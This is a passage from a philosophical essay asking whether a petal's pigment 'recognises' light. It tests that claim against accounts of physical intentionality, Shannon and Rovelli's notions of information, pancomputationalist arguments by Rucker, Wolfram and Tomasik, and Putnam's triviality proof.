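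Causal powers seem to point at things differently from thoughts. People can wish for the impossible, such as being in two places at once, but nothing has the power to bring it about. Molnar answers that some mental states, such as pains, can't have impossible objects either, though he accepts that wishes don't fit his picture and that the two kinds of intentionality are "not exactly similar". Alexander Bird adds that thoughts depend on things outside the thinker, and that objects cause thoughts, not the other way round. *Physical Intentionality, Extrinsicness, and the Direction of Causation* (2016) disputes both points and argues that dispositions closely resemble thoughts on two ways of understanding that dependence. Defenders of physical intentionality can also narrow their claim, as William Bauer does in *A Defense of Physical Intentionality* (2022), where he identifies ten marks of intentionality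 but treats only directedness, non-existence and indeterminacy as essential.

A deeper worry is that a power doesn't present its object. A thought about the evening star presents Venus as a bright point in the evening sky, but a particle's electric charge doesn't describe or depict anything. Molnar agrees, but replies that some mental states also point at things without representing them. His main example is pain, which he thinks is directed at the place where it hurts. Pains pass his tests. An amputee can feel pain in a missing foot, an ache may have no sharp edge, and if your finger hurts and you put it in your mouth, it doesn't follow that you have a pain in your mouth. Yet Molnar finds nothing in the pain that describes or stands for the finger.

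Timothy O'Connor (2004), in his review of *Powers*, found this discussion provocative but too brief to convince. The pain example also has a drawback for anyone who wants to show that the pigment recognises light. A headache points to the head at least in the sense that it feels as if it is there, but the pigment feels nothing unless panpsychism is already true. Molnar also holds that a pain is wherever it feels as if it is, so his best example of pointing without representing is one in which error is impossible.

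Powers don't seem able to be wrong, as beliefs can be. A pigment that never meets blue light hasn't made a mistake. Defenders of physical intentionality can fairly reply that desires aren't true or false either, yet a man's desire for an apple is still about apples even if he never gets one. So powers can still be compared to some thoughts, but recognition is like belief in that it can be mistaken, as when someone takes a stranger's umbrella for their own.

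Place describes something that comes closer to error. Animals have powers controlled by negative feedback, in which a system detects and corrects any drift from its course towards an outcome. A hawk that overshoots a mouse turns back. Place thinks this is partly why people are tempted to regard such powers as peculiarly mental. A pigment molecule makes no such correction when it doesn't absorb a passing photon.

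### Where the pigment's power points

If all these replies succeed and the pigment's power has genuine intentionality, the power points at the event of absorbing blue light. It points at that event day and night, so the pointing doesn't begin when light strikes the flower. The light's arrival is only when the event takes place.

Once a molecule has absorbed a photon, it has a new power to lose the extra energy. On Molnar's account, this power is directed at the future release of energy, not at the light that has just arrived, so it doesn't classify that light as blue either. Whitehead's prehension at least ran from an event to what had affected it, whereas powers are directed at their own effects. To recognise the light, the molecule would have to be in a state that was about the light and represented it, rightly or wrongly, as being of some kind.

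## Whether carrying information is a step towards knowing

A causal power is directed at an effect that may never happen, whereas information seems to lead from an effect back to its cause. A wet pavement carries information about last night's rain, and in the same sense an excited pigment molecule carries information about the light that excited it. Information might therefore supply what the flower claim has lacked so far, a state in the petal that is about the light.

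### Half a bit about the light

Mutual information is how much knowing the state of one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Its unit is the bit, the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Shannon called his measure of uncertainty entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where the p's are the probabilities of the alternatives. The mutual information between X and Y is the entropy of X minus the entropy of X that remains, on average, once Y is known.

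Suppose a lamp shines blue or red light on a petal with equal chance. A pigment molecule in the petal tends to be excited after blue light and at rest after red light, and it ends up in the matching state nine times in ten. The four possible outcomes have these probabilities:

| | Molecule excited | Molecule at rest |
|---|---|---|
| Blue light | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Red light | 0.05 | 0.45 |

An observer who can see neither the lamp nor the molecule has 1 bit of uncertainty about the colour. If she then finds the molecule excited, she can be 90 per cent sure that the light was blue, and her remaining uncertainty is −(0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1), or about 0.47 bits. Her remaining uncertainty is the same if she finds the molecule at rest. The molecule's state therefore carries roughly 0.53 bits of information about the light.

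Although the definition mentions knowing, it requires only the observer to understand how pigments behave and doesn't require the molecule to know anything.

Mutual information is also symmetric, so the colour of the light carries the same 0.53 bits about the molecule as the molecule carries about the colour. If carrying information about a thing were a way of recognising it, the light would recognise the petal too.

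A stone passes the same test. Suppose the sun shines on half of all afternoons, and a stone on a garden wall is warm on 90% of sunny afternoons and cool on 90% of cloudy ones. The stone's temperature then carries 0.53 bits of information about the weather.

A molecule doesn't have to be right to carry information, either. One that ended up in the wrong state nine times in ten would still carry 0.53 bits, because an observer could read it backwards. One that was wrong every time would carry a full bit, more than the molecule that is usually right.

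### Signs, signals and differences

Some philosophers have used narrower notions. In 1957 H. P. Grice distinguished the meaning of words from "natural meaning", as when a doctor says that a child's spots mean measles. If the child does not have measles, the spots didn't mean measles, whatever the doctor thought. Natural meaning has a direction, because smoke can mean fire without fire meaning smoke, since some fires burn without it. It also has a content, whereas 0.53 bits is only an amount, and the stone and the molecule have the same amount.

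Fred Dretske tried to explain knowledge using a similarly strict notion of information in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981). On his account, a signal carries the information that the light is blue only if it makes this certain, given what the receiver already knows. The pigment molecule makes it only 90 per cent likely that the light is blue, so it doesn't carry that information. A perfectly reliable pigment would carry it, but Dretske wouldn't have said that the pigment knew anything, because he took knowledge to be belief caused by information.

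Neither natural meaning nor Dretske's information can be false. When red light happens to excite the molecule, on both accounts the molecule fails to indicate blue light rather than indicating it wrongly, so neither account allows the kind of mistake that is possible in recognition.

The anthropologist Gregory Bateson defined a bit of information as "a difference which makes a difference", which adds a causal requirement. Two petals under the same lamp carry mutual information about each other, but neither affects the other, while the lamp affects both. Bateson's definition removes the symmetry of mutual information, but it still covers the stone, whose temperature changes when a cloud passes.

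Bateson himself distinguished a kicked stone, which moves with the energy of the kick, from a kicked dog, which responds with energy from its own metabolism. The petal's pigment molecule is like the stone, because the photon supplies the energy that excites it. This counts against the idea that the petal recognizes light.

### Information with an experiential side

Chalmers borrowed Bateson's phrase for his own two-sided view of information. His main evidence is that experience matches the brain's processing in structure. The colours people experience vary in hue, saturation and intensity, and the visual system also analyses light along three axes. Wherever two colours look different, the brain's processing differs too. Chalmers suggests that experience and processing match because they are two aspects of the same information.

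But the match Chalmers describes holds only for a narrow kind of information. According to *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness*, the differences that correspond to experience lie on pathways that make information widely available for controlling behaviour. The kidneys respond to salt in the blood all day without anyone feeling it. Chalmers could say that the kidneys have faint experiences of their own, but nothing in the evidence about colour suggests this. That evidence supports linking experience to all information no better than it supports linking experience only to information the whole organism can use.

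Chalmers goes further partly because fundamental properties tend to be widespread, so it would be odd if experience arose only now and then. He also points out that a mouse processes information more simply than a person does and presumably has simpler experiences. He sees no obvious point at which experience would disappear as the processing gets simpler, and in his 1996 book he continues down to a thermostat and asks what it might be like to be one. He imagines three bare feelings, perhaps a little like seeing only black, only white or only grey, though he thinks even this comparison gives them too much structure.

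William Seager replied in 1995 that anyone who takes experience to be fundamental should accept some form of panpsychism. He found support in quantum experiments where particles that can pass through either of two slits build up a striped pattern on a screen. If anything records which slit each particle took, the stripes vanish, even if nobody reads the record. Information about the path seems to affect the pattern. However, physicists can describe the record as a correlation between the particle and whatever recorded it, and that description doesn't require the record to know the path.

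Even if Chalmers is right and a thermostat has faint feelings, they needn't be about temperature. If an electrician connected the same switch to a light sensor, its states would differ from one another in the same way as before. On Chalmers's proposal, the experience would also keep the same structure, so that structure couldn't show whether it was an experience of warmth or of light. Any experience in a pigment molecule with two states would have even less structure to show what it was about.

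The philosopher Patrick Spät explains mind in terms of information. *Consciousness and Automated Reasoning* (Barthelmeß, Furbach and Schon, 2020) summarises his "gradual panpsychism" as the view that mind in its simplest form is the ability to process information in Bateson's sense, and that more complex matter has more developed forms of mind. When several differences arise in a system, it has to select among them, and on this view the selection counts as a decision. Spät therefore attributes at least rudimentary mental properties to cells, bacteria and even electrons.

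Spät's view is closer to the flower claim than Chalmers's proposal is, because a pigment molecule might have the simplest kind of mind Spät describes. But "decision" is too strong a word here. A raindrop that lands on a mountain ridge runs down one side or the other without deciding anything. If processing information means only changing state in response to a difference, petals do have minds in Spät's sense, but only because he defines "mind" that way.

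### Rovelli's relative information

The physicist Carlo Rovelli uses mutual information, which he calls relative information, to interpret quantum mechanics. On his view, a physical system has definite properties only relative to another system it interacts with, and any system can be the "observer", including an atom. In *Relational Quantum Mechanics* (1996), he allows that any physical system may contain information about another, whether or not it understands meaning.

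*Meaning = Information + Evolution* (Rovelli, 2016) defines relative information by counting possible states. If A can be in N_A states and B in N_B, but physical constraints allow only N_AB combinations, then A and B have log₂(N_A × N_B) − log₂ N_AB bits of information about each other. For example, each end of a compass needle can be a north or a south pole, which would give four combinations, but the two ends must be opposite poles. That leaves two combinations, so each end has 1 bit of information about the other. This is nearly twice what the pigment molecule has about the light, even though neither end has detected anything.

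Relative information also depends on what could have happened. Rovelli points out that two red things aren't correlated just because both are red. They are correlated if each could have been another colour but the two would always have matched. If the lamp shone blue 99 times in 100, the same molecule in the petal would carry only about 0.025 bits about the light, even though blue light would affect it exactly as before. The amount of information therefore doesn't depend only on what happens in a single interaction between light and flower.

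The philosopher John Searle objects to theories that build consciousness out of information because, he says, information in Shannon's sense depends on an observer. The neuroscientists Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi reply that they use a different notion, integrated information, which doesn't. Rovelli offers another answer in *Relative information at the foundation of physics* (2013), where he argues that the interaction between two systems settles which of their features matter. He imagines a box of balls, some white and some black, some charged and some neutral. If the white balls are all on the left, the box looks orderly to most people but disorderly to a colour-blind person with an electrometer. Both are right, because each responds to a different feature.

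A pigment responds to a photon's energy whether or not anyone measures it, so Searle's objection doesn't show that the correlation between light and pigment needs an observer. His objection is stronger if he means that a correlation isn't a message until something uses it as one.

Rovelli's talk of observers and perspectives can make physics sound mental, and he has considered whether it is. Adlam's *The Combination Problem for Relational Quantum Mechanics* (2024) quotes his remark that relationalism "can be seen as a very mild form of panpsychism", along with his qualification that it is perhaps not panpsychism, because nothing is specifically mental about one system's properties relative to another. His *Relations and Panpsychism* (2021) concludes that modern physics may vindicate the panpsychist idea that something like a perspective exists everywhere, but that this undermines the motives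 for the genuine forms of panpsychism. *Tractatus Quanticus* (2025), which he wrote with Niccolò Covoni, compares perspectives to the reference systems of relativity theory. Physicists can describe a station as moving relative to a train, for example, without supposing that the train perceives the station.

Goff, replying to Rovelli in *Putting Consciousness First*, says "perspective" is ambiguous. When people say a bat has a perspective, they usually mean there is something it is like to be a bat. When Rovelli says an electron has one, he means that his theory describes systems only in relation to one another. Goff says being "sensitive" to red objects is ambiguous too, since a system can respond to red without experiencing it. Closer To Truth's *Rovelli's Relational Physics* quotes the journalist George Musser as saying that physics may well be relational but subjective experience doesn't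 seem to be.

D'Ariano and Faggin, in *Hard Problem and Free Will*, defend a panpsychism that tries to explain why experience is private. They propose that a system carrying information experiences it, and that the information must be quantum because quantum information is intrinsically private. But they start from the hypothesis that information and experience are linked, so their theory can't be evidence for that link.

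The philosopher Mauro Dorato broadly defends Rovelli's interpretation but would rather avoid the word "information". In *Rovelli's relational quantum mechanics, monism and quantum becoming*, Dorato (2013) worries that the word suggests conscious observers, which Rovelli wanted to keep out of the foundations of physics. He recommends speaking of a physical correlation instead, and he stresses that it is symmetric, so the observed system also stores information about the observer. In these terms, step 2 of the flower argument is only the claim that the states of the petal and the light correlate, which is true but adds very little to step 1.

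### From correlation to knowledge

Covoni and Rovelli say that relative information physically underpins knowledge. This is plausible, since someone who knows that the kettle is on presumably has a brain whose state correlates with the kettle's. But this makes correlation necessary for knowledge, while the claim that light striking a flower is a form of recognition needs correlation to be sufficient.

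Adlam discusses a case that shows the difference between carrying information and knowing. Two particles can interact so that their spins match whether a physicist measures them as up or down or as left or right. Each particle then seems to have information about the other's spin along both axes, and so to "know" two incompatible facts, because quantum mechanics doesn't allow a spin to have definite values along both at once. Rovelli and Andrea Di Biagio reply that the details of the interaction may pick out one axis. Adlam doubts that this will always work and thinks it doesn't have to, because we can say that the particle has no knowledge.

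Rovelli thinks correlation is too common to explain meaning, so he also requires it to be useful to a living thing. Suppose a hungry bacterium is equally likely to have food on its left or its right, and its internal state sends it the correct way nine times in ten. That state carries 0.53 bits about the food, as much as the pigment molecule carries about the light. If the bacterium starves whenever it goes the wrong way, its chance of starving is 10 per cent, but breaking the link between its internal state and the food would raise that to 50 per cent. Rovelli calls this difference of 0.4 the "significance" of the information, adapting a model by Artemy Kolchinsky and David Wolpert.

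This also makes it possible to say when the information is wrong. If the bacterium's state sends it left when the food is on the right, Rovelli says, the information in that state is "not true". The stone's state cannot be wrong in this way because the stone has no survival at stake.

If the petal's pigment stopped absorbing blue light selectively, the petal would lose its yellow colour, fewer bees might visit, and the plant might produce fewer seeds. Rovelli counts reproduction as well as survival, so the correlation between light and pigment may be meaningful by his definition, though for the plant rather than the molecule. But the plant doesn't use the pigment's state to find out anything about the light. Rovelli's definition seems too broad, because it covers any correlation that benefits an organism, including those that don't guide what the organism does. He doesn't treat meaningful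 information as already mental, however. He says that anything mental requires a mind, and that a mind requires a brain.

### If mind comes in degrees

A defender of the flower claim can reply that knowing isn't all or nothing. A botanist knows more about a flower than a toddler does, and a toddler knows more than a bee. On this view the petal's 0.53 bits are knowledge too, but far less than the botanist has. Spät's gradual panpsychism has this form, so Spät doesn't have to say where in nature mind suddenly begins.

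Some properties do work like this. Everything has a temperature, and an ice cube just has a lower one than a stove. But fluency in French also comes in degrees, and a doorknob has none. There may be no exact moment at which a learner starts to speak French, but it doesn't follow that everything speaks it a little. The defender therefore has to say what the scale measures and show that a petal has some of it.

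A scale that runs from carrying information to knowing can't be measured in bits. When a signal passes through several stages, each stage can lose information about the source but can't add any. Leaving memory aside, the light that enters a bee's eye carries at least as much information about the flower as the bee's retina does, and the retina carries at least as much as the brain cells that tell flowers from leaves. If more bits meant more knowledge, the light would count as knowing at least as much about the flower as the bee does.

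Recognition depends on losing information. A commuter who recognises her umbrella has to ignore whether it is wet or dry, open or folded. Dretske argued in 1981 that a system which keeps every detail hasn't yet treated different things as the same kind of thing. But losing information isn't enough, because a blurred photograph loses plenty without recognising anything.

Rovelli's measure of significance is a better candidate because the stone scores zero on it. But holding your breath under water matters far more to survival than recognising a tune does, and it doesn't take more knowledge.

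A more promising scale would measure what a thing can do with its information, such as how many different actions the information can guide, and whether the thing can combine it with earlier information and correct its own mistakes. A bee that switches to yellow flowers after finding no nectar in several blue ones would score above zero. A pigment molecule would score exactly zero, because it normally loses its excitation within a tiny fraction of a second and then responds to the next photon just as it did to the last.

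## The view that everything computes and that computing is a kind of mind

A pigment molecule that carries half a bit about the light may do nothing further with it. Step 3 of the flower argument would imply that the molecule does more, because it counts every lawful transformation of information as computation. In *The Lifebox, the Seashell, and the Soul*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Rudy Rucker (2005) writes that information is static and that computations transform it. If the molecule computes when light excites it, and if computing is a simple kind of thinking, then the molecule thinks.

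### Four claims under one name

"Pancomputationalism" can mean any of four claims:

- A computation could model any physical system.
- Every physical system performs some computation.
- Every physical system performs every computation, or at least a vast number of unrelated ones.
- The universe is, at bottom, a computer.

The first is the weakest. A hurricane isn't a computer just because meteorologists model hurricanes on computers, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* makes the same point about rocks and rivers. In *A Dialogue Concerning Two World Systems* (2009), Gordana Dodig-Crnkovic argues that a process can count as one of its own models, and concludes that it calculates its own behaviour. But people use a model in place of the original, so a process isn't a model of itself, just as a town isn't a map of itself. She also quotes the physicist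 Richard Feynman, who was bothered that a computer would need infinitely many steps to work out what happens in any tiny region of space. This could equally mean that nature doesn't compute what happens there.

Philosophers call the second claim limited pancomputationalism. Chalmers accepts it because he thinks a computation is a pattern of causes and effects, and everything has some such pattern. On this view, a petal and a laptop perform different computations, and the facts about each object determine which ones it performs. One difficulty is that a single object may perform too many computations. Astronomers could model the same galaxy as a grid with large or small cells and long or short time steps, and several of these descriptions might be accurate. The galaxy then seems to perform all the corresponding computations at once, unless there is some reason to single one out.

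The third claim, unlimited pancomputationalism, follows if a system runs a program whenever somebody could match the system's states to the program's. In *Does Every Physical System Compute?*, on The Brains Blog, the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini points out that a piece of the Berlin Wall would then run Microsoft Word. Hilary Putnam argued for a version of this claim in 1988, but most philosophers of computation regard it as a disaster. It wouldn't help the flower claim, because the petal and the flowerpot would both run programs for recognising light and for recognising faces.

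The fourth claim comes from physics and computer science. Konrad Zuse and Edward Fredkin proposed that the universe is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that each update their state according to their neighbours' states. Space and time would then have to be discrete at some scale too small to observe. Others think the universe is a quantum computer, though this may only restate quantum mechanics in new terms. Some go further and say that physical things consist of computation, with no hardware underneath. Piccinini objects that nobody has clearly explained what this means. Even if the universe is a computer, a petal might be only part of that computer, as a transistor is part of a phone.

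### Theory or metaphor?

The philosopher Vincent Müller wrote *Pancomputationalism* in 2008 as a reply to Dodig-Crnkovic and posted it online in 2025. He imagines someone watching a ball bounce to a stop and saying that it is all computation. They might mean that bouncing is nothing but computing, that a computational description fully explains the bouncing, or only that such a description is sometimes useful.

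Müller thinks the first of these has absurd consequences. If the computation alone determined the physical process, anything that performed the same computation would be the same process, so a meteorologist who simulated a hurricane would produce a real one.

His objection to the second is that a process doesn't determine which computation describes it. He gives the string 000110111001, in which the first eight digits are four pairs of inputs and the last four are the outputs. If the digits are read at face value, the process outputs 1 when its two inputs match and 0 otherwise. But if 0 stands for one and 1 for zero, which nothing in the string rules out, the same process adds the two inputs without carrying.

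Müller accepts the third reading, on which "everything computes" is a useful metaphor. Rucker partly agrees. In the slides for his 2009 talk *Everything is a Computation*, he wrote that the title is at some level only a metaphor, but that he wanted to push it as far as possible.

The five-step argument works only if a petal literally computes. Electricians find it helpful to compare electric current to flowing water, but that doesn't make electricity wet. Similarly, even if it is useful to describe a petal as computing, it doesn't follow that the petal has any property that comes with real computing, such as a simple kind of thought.

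### Rucker's nine steps

Rucker pushed the idea furthest in January 2008, when he posted *A Formal Proof of Panpsychism and Hylozoism* on his blog while writing a novel called *Hylozoic*. Hylozoism is the view that everything is alive. In outline, the proof runs:

1. Every physical thing is a computation.
2. It is also a "gnarly" computation, meaning a complex and unpredictable one.
3. Every gnarly computation in nature is universal.
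4. Consciousness is universal computation plus self-reflection.
5. Any complex system can be regarded as reflecting on itself.
6. So every physical thing is conscious.
7. Life is universal computation plus memory.
8. Every physical thing has memory, through its interactions with the universe.
9. So every physical thing is alive.

A universal computer can do the work of any other computer, given the right instructions. A pocket calculator isn't universal, because it can only do the sums its designers built into it. A laptop can be a calculator, a typewriter or a chess opponent, depending on its software. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that one machine could do all these jobs. A strictly universal computer needs unlimited memory, so a laptop only comes close.

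Step 3 relies on Stephen Wolfram's principle of computational equivalence. Wolfram, a physicist and software developer, had studied very simple cellular automata made of a single row of black and white cells. In one of them, rule 110, a white cell turns black if its right-hand neighbour is black, and a black cell turns white only if both its neighbours are black. Matthew Cook proved that this rule is universal. Wolpert and Korbel (2025) point out in *What does it mean for a system to compute?* that the proof is for an infinitely long row, and that somebody has to choose how the pattern of cells encodes a problem and its answer.

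If two short rules about neighbours are enough for universality, it may be common in nature. In *A New Kind of Science*, Wolfram proposes that almost all processes that aren't obviously simple are equally sophisticated as computations. On his view, there is essentially one highest level of sophistication, and a turbulent stream reaches it just as a brain does. He concludes that people are no more sophisticated in computation or intelligence than many systems in nature.

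### Does every object compute universally?

Rucker defines a computation as a process that obeys finitely describable rules. On that definition, step 1 means little more than that physicists could write down the laws of nature. Wolfram says more cautiously that we can view every process as a computation, and in 2005 Rucker wasn't sure whether he accepted even that.

The absorption of light is an awkward case for step 1 because it is partly random. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry argues that random processes shouldn't count as computations, since nobody can use one to solve a problem. *Mind is a universally distributed quality* (Rucker, 2006) predicts that a deterministic theory will replace quantum mechanics, though Rucker could instead allow rules that give only probabilities.

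Step 2 is doubtful for many ordinary objects. In *Life is a Gnarly Computation* (2007), the talk behind the proof, Rucker places gnarly processes between those that die out or repeat and those that look random. He claims that even a motionless rock is gnarly, and asks his audience to picture its atoms as balls joined by vibrating springs. In *Everything Is Alive*, he puts the number of balls in a stone at ten octillion (10^28). But if the springs are ideal, the motion of any number of balls is a combination of regular vibrations, which isn't gnarly. The bonds in a real rock aren't ideal springs, so its motion is less regular, but the number of atoms alone doesn't show that it is gnarly.

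The proof also drops important qualifications. Rucker said in his talk that nearly everything in nature is gnarly, and Wolfram's principle covers almost all processes that aren't obviously simple, but the proof uses "every" in both places. Wolfram's own claim also goes well beyond his evidence. He calls it a "bold hypothesis" in *The Principle of Computational Equivalence*, the chapter that introduces it. He had proofs for a few rules, such as rule 110, and a strong suspicion that many more were universal. Even if he is right about almost all complex processes, a single molecule absorbing a photon could easily be an exception.

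One reader of Rucker's post objected that a hydrogen atom has too few states to be a universal computer. For example, it can't represent a xenon atom, which has a far more complicated nucleus. In theory, a hydrogen atom has infinitely many energy levels, so the number of states doesn't quite rule it out. But the higher levels lie very close together, and an atom in one of them easily loses its electron, so it would make a very poor memory. A universal computer also has to follow stored instructions, and there is no sign that a hydrogen atom can.

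Rucker had suggested an answer two years earlier. He thought even a single electron might compute universally if it received a steady stream of structured input, much as a person listens to music. But most of the computing could then be in the stream. Similarly, a clerk with a pencil, a rulebook and endless paper can carry out any computation, but this doesn't make the pencil a universal computer.

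A universal system might not be computing anything interesting. A laptop that could run a flight simulator isn't running one while it sits idle. The same reader compared a complex but unstructured system to a giant computer with no software. This is a serious problem for any attempt to infer minds from universality, because universality concerns what a system could do with the right starting conditions. Wolfram's principle is partly an attempt to solve this problem, since it says that even typical starting conditions usually lead to sophisticated computation. But sophisticated computation needn't be the kind that a mind performs.

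### From computing to consciousness

Rucker gives no argument for step 4. He may be defining the word "consciousness", in which case step 6 means only that everything computes universally and reflects on itself, which doesn't settle whether a rock feels anything. Or he may be making a claim about the consciousness people already know from their own case, which would need evidence. A laptop that monitors its own temperature and battery plausibly meets both conditions, but people disagree about whether it feels anything.

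Rucker's 2006 essay is also hard to reconcile with step 4. He says that a universal computer could emulate the workings of his brain, but that he senses a "residue" beyond this, which he calls the inner light. If this residue exists, consciousness involves more than computation and self-reflection.

Step 5 has a simpler fault. Something can be regarded as reflecting on itself without actually doing so, just as an audience can regard a ventriloquist's dummy as talking when only the ventriloquist is. To reach step 6, Rucker needs every physical thing to actually reflect on itself. A phone does something like this when it detects that its battery is low and dims its screen, because one of its states tracks another and changes what the phone does. An excited pigment molecule has no second state that tracks its excitation.

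The steps about life have a similar weakness. Rucker asks whether a fluttering flag is alive, and accepts that it would have to remember its earlier states. He raises the objection that natural systems lose energy and so forget. In the talk, he answered that "the One Mind" already remembers for each object, which assumes a mind larger than any the proof was supposed to establish. In the proof itself, he appeals only to the flag's interactions with the universe. But the flag's effects on the surrounding air are not the flag's memory, just as footprints on a beach are not the walker's memory.

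### Tomasik's kinds of consciousness

Brian Tomasik, who writes about the ethics of suffering, reaches panpsychism without relying on universal computation. In *Flavors of Computation Are Flavors of Consciousness* (2014), he doubts that such a technical property could mark where experience begins. He defines computation as any lawlike transition from input conditions to output conditions, whether or not a Turing machine could carry it out. Every physical process fits this definition, and every computation is a physical process, so the two are the same.

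Tomasik begins by imagining that someone describes everything in your brain to an ordinary person in physical terms, without using words such as "feeling" or "vision". The listener would probably conclude that the brain was an unconscious machine. Since that conclusion would be wrong, Tomasik thinks our ordinary way of judging what is conscious must be badly mistaken.

Tomasik then looks for a sharp break between conscious processes and the rest, and doesn't find one. Many neuroscientists associate consciousness with signals that the brain broadcasts widely, including to memory and speech. But this broadcasting comes in degrees, and Tomasik thinks any cutoff would be arbitrary. He proposes instead that consciousness is computation, and that different computations are different kinds of consciousness. On his view, a machine that looked up every answer in an enormous table would also be conscious,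 but its consciousness would be shallower than that of a person who worked out the same answers.

Tomasik calls this view "functionalist panpsychism". He rejects the idea, held by some other panpsychists, that matter has a hidden inner nature. He thinks "consciousness" is another way of regarding what a system does, and he describes applying the word so widely as a kind of poetry.

The argument from the man in the street doesn't give Tomasik's view enough support. People might well fail to spot consciousness in some places where it exists, but that is no reason to think it exists everywhere they fail to see it.

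Consciousness, like fluency in French, could come in degrees and still be entirely absent from most things. Tomasik considers a similar objection, which he credits to Augustine Lee, that a car can drive but its steering wheel doesn't have a little "drive-ness" of its own. He calls this a valid point, but replies that how much mind we find in simple physics depends on how broadly we define "mind", and that the operations we call consciousness are more varied and more fundamental than driving. They are certainly more varied, but panpsychists and their critics disagree about whether they are more fundamental.

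He also argues that every system resembles every concept at least slightly, so no system has exactly zero consciousness. By the same reasoning, a steering wheel drives a little. The conclusion may be true, but most people mean much more by consciousness than a slight resemblance to a conscious brain.

### How little this gives the flower

Tomasik himself warns against reading full minds into simple systems. While carrying flies outdoors in a plastic bag, he once wondered whether this was what it felt like to be a proton pump, a protein that moves protons across a cell membrane. He decided it wasn't, because his experience depended on seeing the flies, making an effort and understanding the task, and a proton pump has no machinery for any of these.

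A pigment molecule does even less. On Tomasik's view, its absorption of a photon is a kind of consciousness, but that consciousness is nothing more than what the molecule does, so a chemist who fully understood the absorption would not be missing any hidden feeling of blueness.

Tomasik lists what he thinks pain probably involves in a brain: classifying a stimulus as bad, reacting against it, attending to its source, learning from it, remembering it and trying to escape. Of these, classifying is closest to recognition. If a brain needs extra machinery to classify a stimulus, then the molecule doesn't classify light merely by changing in a lawlike way. The whole flower does more than the molecule, because its cells also grow and signal to one another, and Tomasik attributes some consciousness to plants. But he thinks even insects are vastly more complex than plants, and he gives their consciousness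 more weight. Someone who accepts his view can still deny that the petal's response to light is anything like a bee's recognition of a flower.

### Computing and merely changing

The main objection to both Rucker and Tomasik is that their definitions make "computes" mean little more than "changes lawfully". Tomasik invites readers to replace "computations" with "physical processes" throughout his essay. If we do the same in the flower argument, step 3 becomes the claim that lawful change is a physical process, which nobody denies. Step 4 becomes the claim that every physical process is a simple kind of cognition. This premise could no longer persuade anyone who doubts that petals recognise light, because it already contains almost the whole conclusion.

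Step 4 sounds plausible because people think of computers that play chess or translate letters. Step 3 is true only if "computation" also covers processes like a puddle drying in the sun. The argument works only if a single meaning of "computation" makes both steps true, and this wide meaning doesn't make step 4 true.

Defenders of limited pancomputationalism can reasonably reply that a rock and a laptop compute in the same sense, and that the important difference between them is which computations they perform. This preserves the idea that particular computations explain thinking. But it doesn't help the claim that light striking a flower is a form of recognition, because defenders of that claim would then have to show that absorbing a photon is the right sort of computation.

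Piccinini's narrower, mechanistic account defines a computing system as a mechanism whose parts have the function of processing certain physical states according to a rule. The rule must depend on differences within those states and not on any particular material. An abacus and a calculator can add the same numbers, one with beads and the other with voltages. A stomach also has a function, but digestion depends on particular chemicals, so the stomach doesn't compute. A rock doesn't compute either, because its parts have no functions.

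A petal's pigment may well have the function of making the flower visible to bees. But it does this by absorbing some colours and not others, and beads or voltages that followed the same rule wouldn't attract a bee. On Piccinini's account, then, the pigment doesn't compute. Other parts of the plant might compute. Wolpert and Korbel note that biologists often describe the gene networks in living cells as a kind of logic circuit, and a flower's cells contain such networks.

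Piccinini's account has a cost. He ties functions to the goals of organisms, so an exact copy of a calculator that formed by chance on a lifeless planet wouldn't compute, even if it displayed the right sums. The neuroscientist Nima Dehghani (2026), in *Autonomous Physical Computation*, proposes a test that doesn't mention goals. Suppose that F is what physics does to a system in one step, Π sorts the system's many physical states into a few abstract ones, and G is a rule for the abstract states. The system computes G only if

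Π(F(x)) = G(Π(x))

for every physical state x in the relevant range. In other words, letting the physics run and then sorting the result must give the same answer as sorting first and then applying the rule. The match must also survive small disturbances.

Dehghani adds that a system computes on its own only if one of its internal states selects the next operation. He considers a droplet that bounces on a vibrating bath of liquid. The ripples it makes record where it has been and steer where it goes next, so it has a physical memory. By shifting the timing of the bounces, experimenters made the droplet retrace its path and erase the record. Dehghani doesn't count the droplet as an autonomous computer, because the experimenters caused the shift.

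A pigment molecule might just pass the first test. If we sort its states into "excited" and "at rest", it reliably follows the rule "go to rest". But it fails the further condition, because its next excitation depends on whether a photon arrives, not on an operation the molecule has selected.

Piccinini's account also allows for mistakes. If a faulty calculator shows 5 for 2 + 2, it has miscalculated, because it was supposed to add. On a purely causal account, it has correctly computed some other function. On Tomasik's definition, so has a pigment molecule that doesn't absorb a passing photon.

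## Whether a computation is really in the object: Putnam, Chalmers and Bishop

Dehghani's test begins by sorting an object's many physical states into a few abstract ones. The more freely people may sort, the easier the test is to pass. With no restrictions, an object would count as performing a computation whenever somebody could pair its states with the computation's states so that the paired states occurred in the same order. Philosophers call this the simple mapping account of implementation. Schweizer (2019), in *Triviality Arguments Reconsidered*, likes it because it adds no assumptions to the mathematical theory of computation.

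In 1988 Hilary Putnam used an account much like this one to argue that every ordinary object implements every machine of a certain simple kind. Putnam had helped found computational functionalism in the 1960s, but now wanted to show that it couldn't be the basis of a theory of mind.

### Putnam's proof, with a petal

A finite-state automaton is an abstract machine with a limited number of states and a rule about which state follows which. Putnam's example has two states, A and B, and switches from one to the other at every step. If it starts in A, its first seven states are ABABABA. His proof concerns an arbitrary object between 12:00 and 12:07. For a petal in sunlight, it runs like this:

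1. The petal is never in exactly the same total state twice. A total state is the petal's physical condition in every detail. Putnam thinks ordinary objects don't repeat themselves, because radiation and gravity from their changing surroundings always reach them.
2. Divide the seven minutes into one-minute stages. Let s₁ be the set of all the total states the petal passes through from 12:00 until just before 12:01, s₂ the set for the next minute, and so on up to s₇. Since no total state recurs, no two sets overlap.
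3. Define physical state a as "s₁ or s₃ or s₅ or s₇", and physical state b as "s₂ or s₄ or s₆".
4. Let a stand for A, and b for B.
5. The petal then goes through abababa, which stands for ABABABA.
6. Each state also causes the next, because the petal's condition at one moment, the laws of nature and whatever reaches the petal from outside together determine its later condition.

| Minute beginning | 12:00 | 12:01 | 12:02 | 12:03 | 12:04 | 12:05 | 12:06 |
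|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petal's stage | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ | s₄ | s₅ | s₆ | s₇ |
| Defined physical state | a | b | a | b | a | b | a |
| Machine's state | A | B | A | B | A | B | A |

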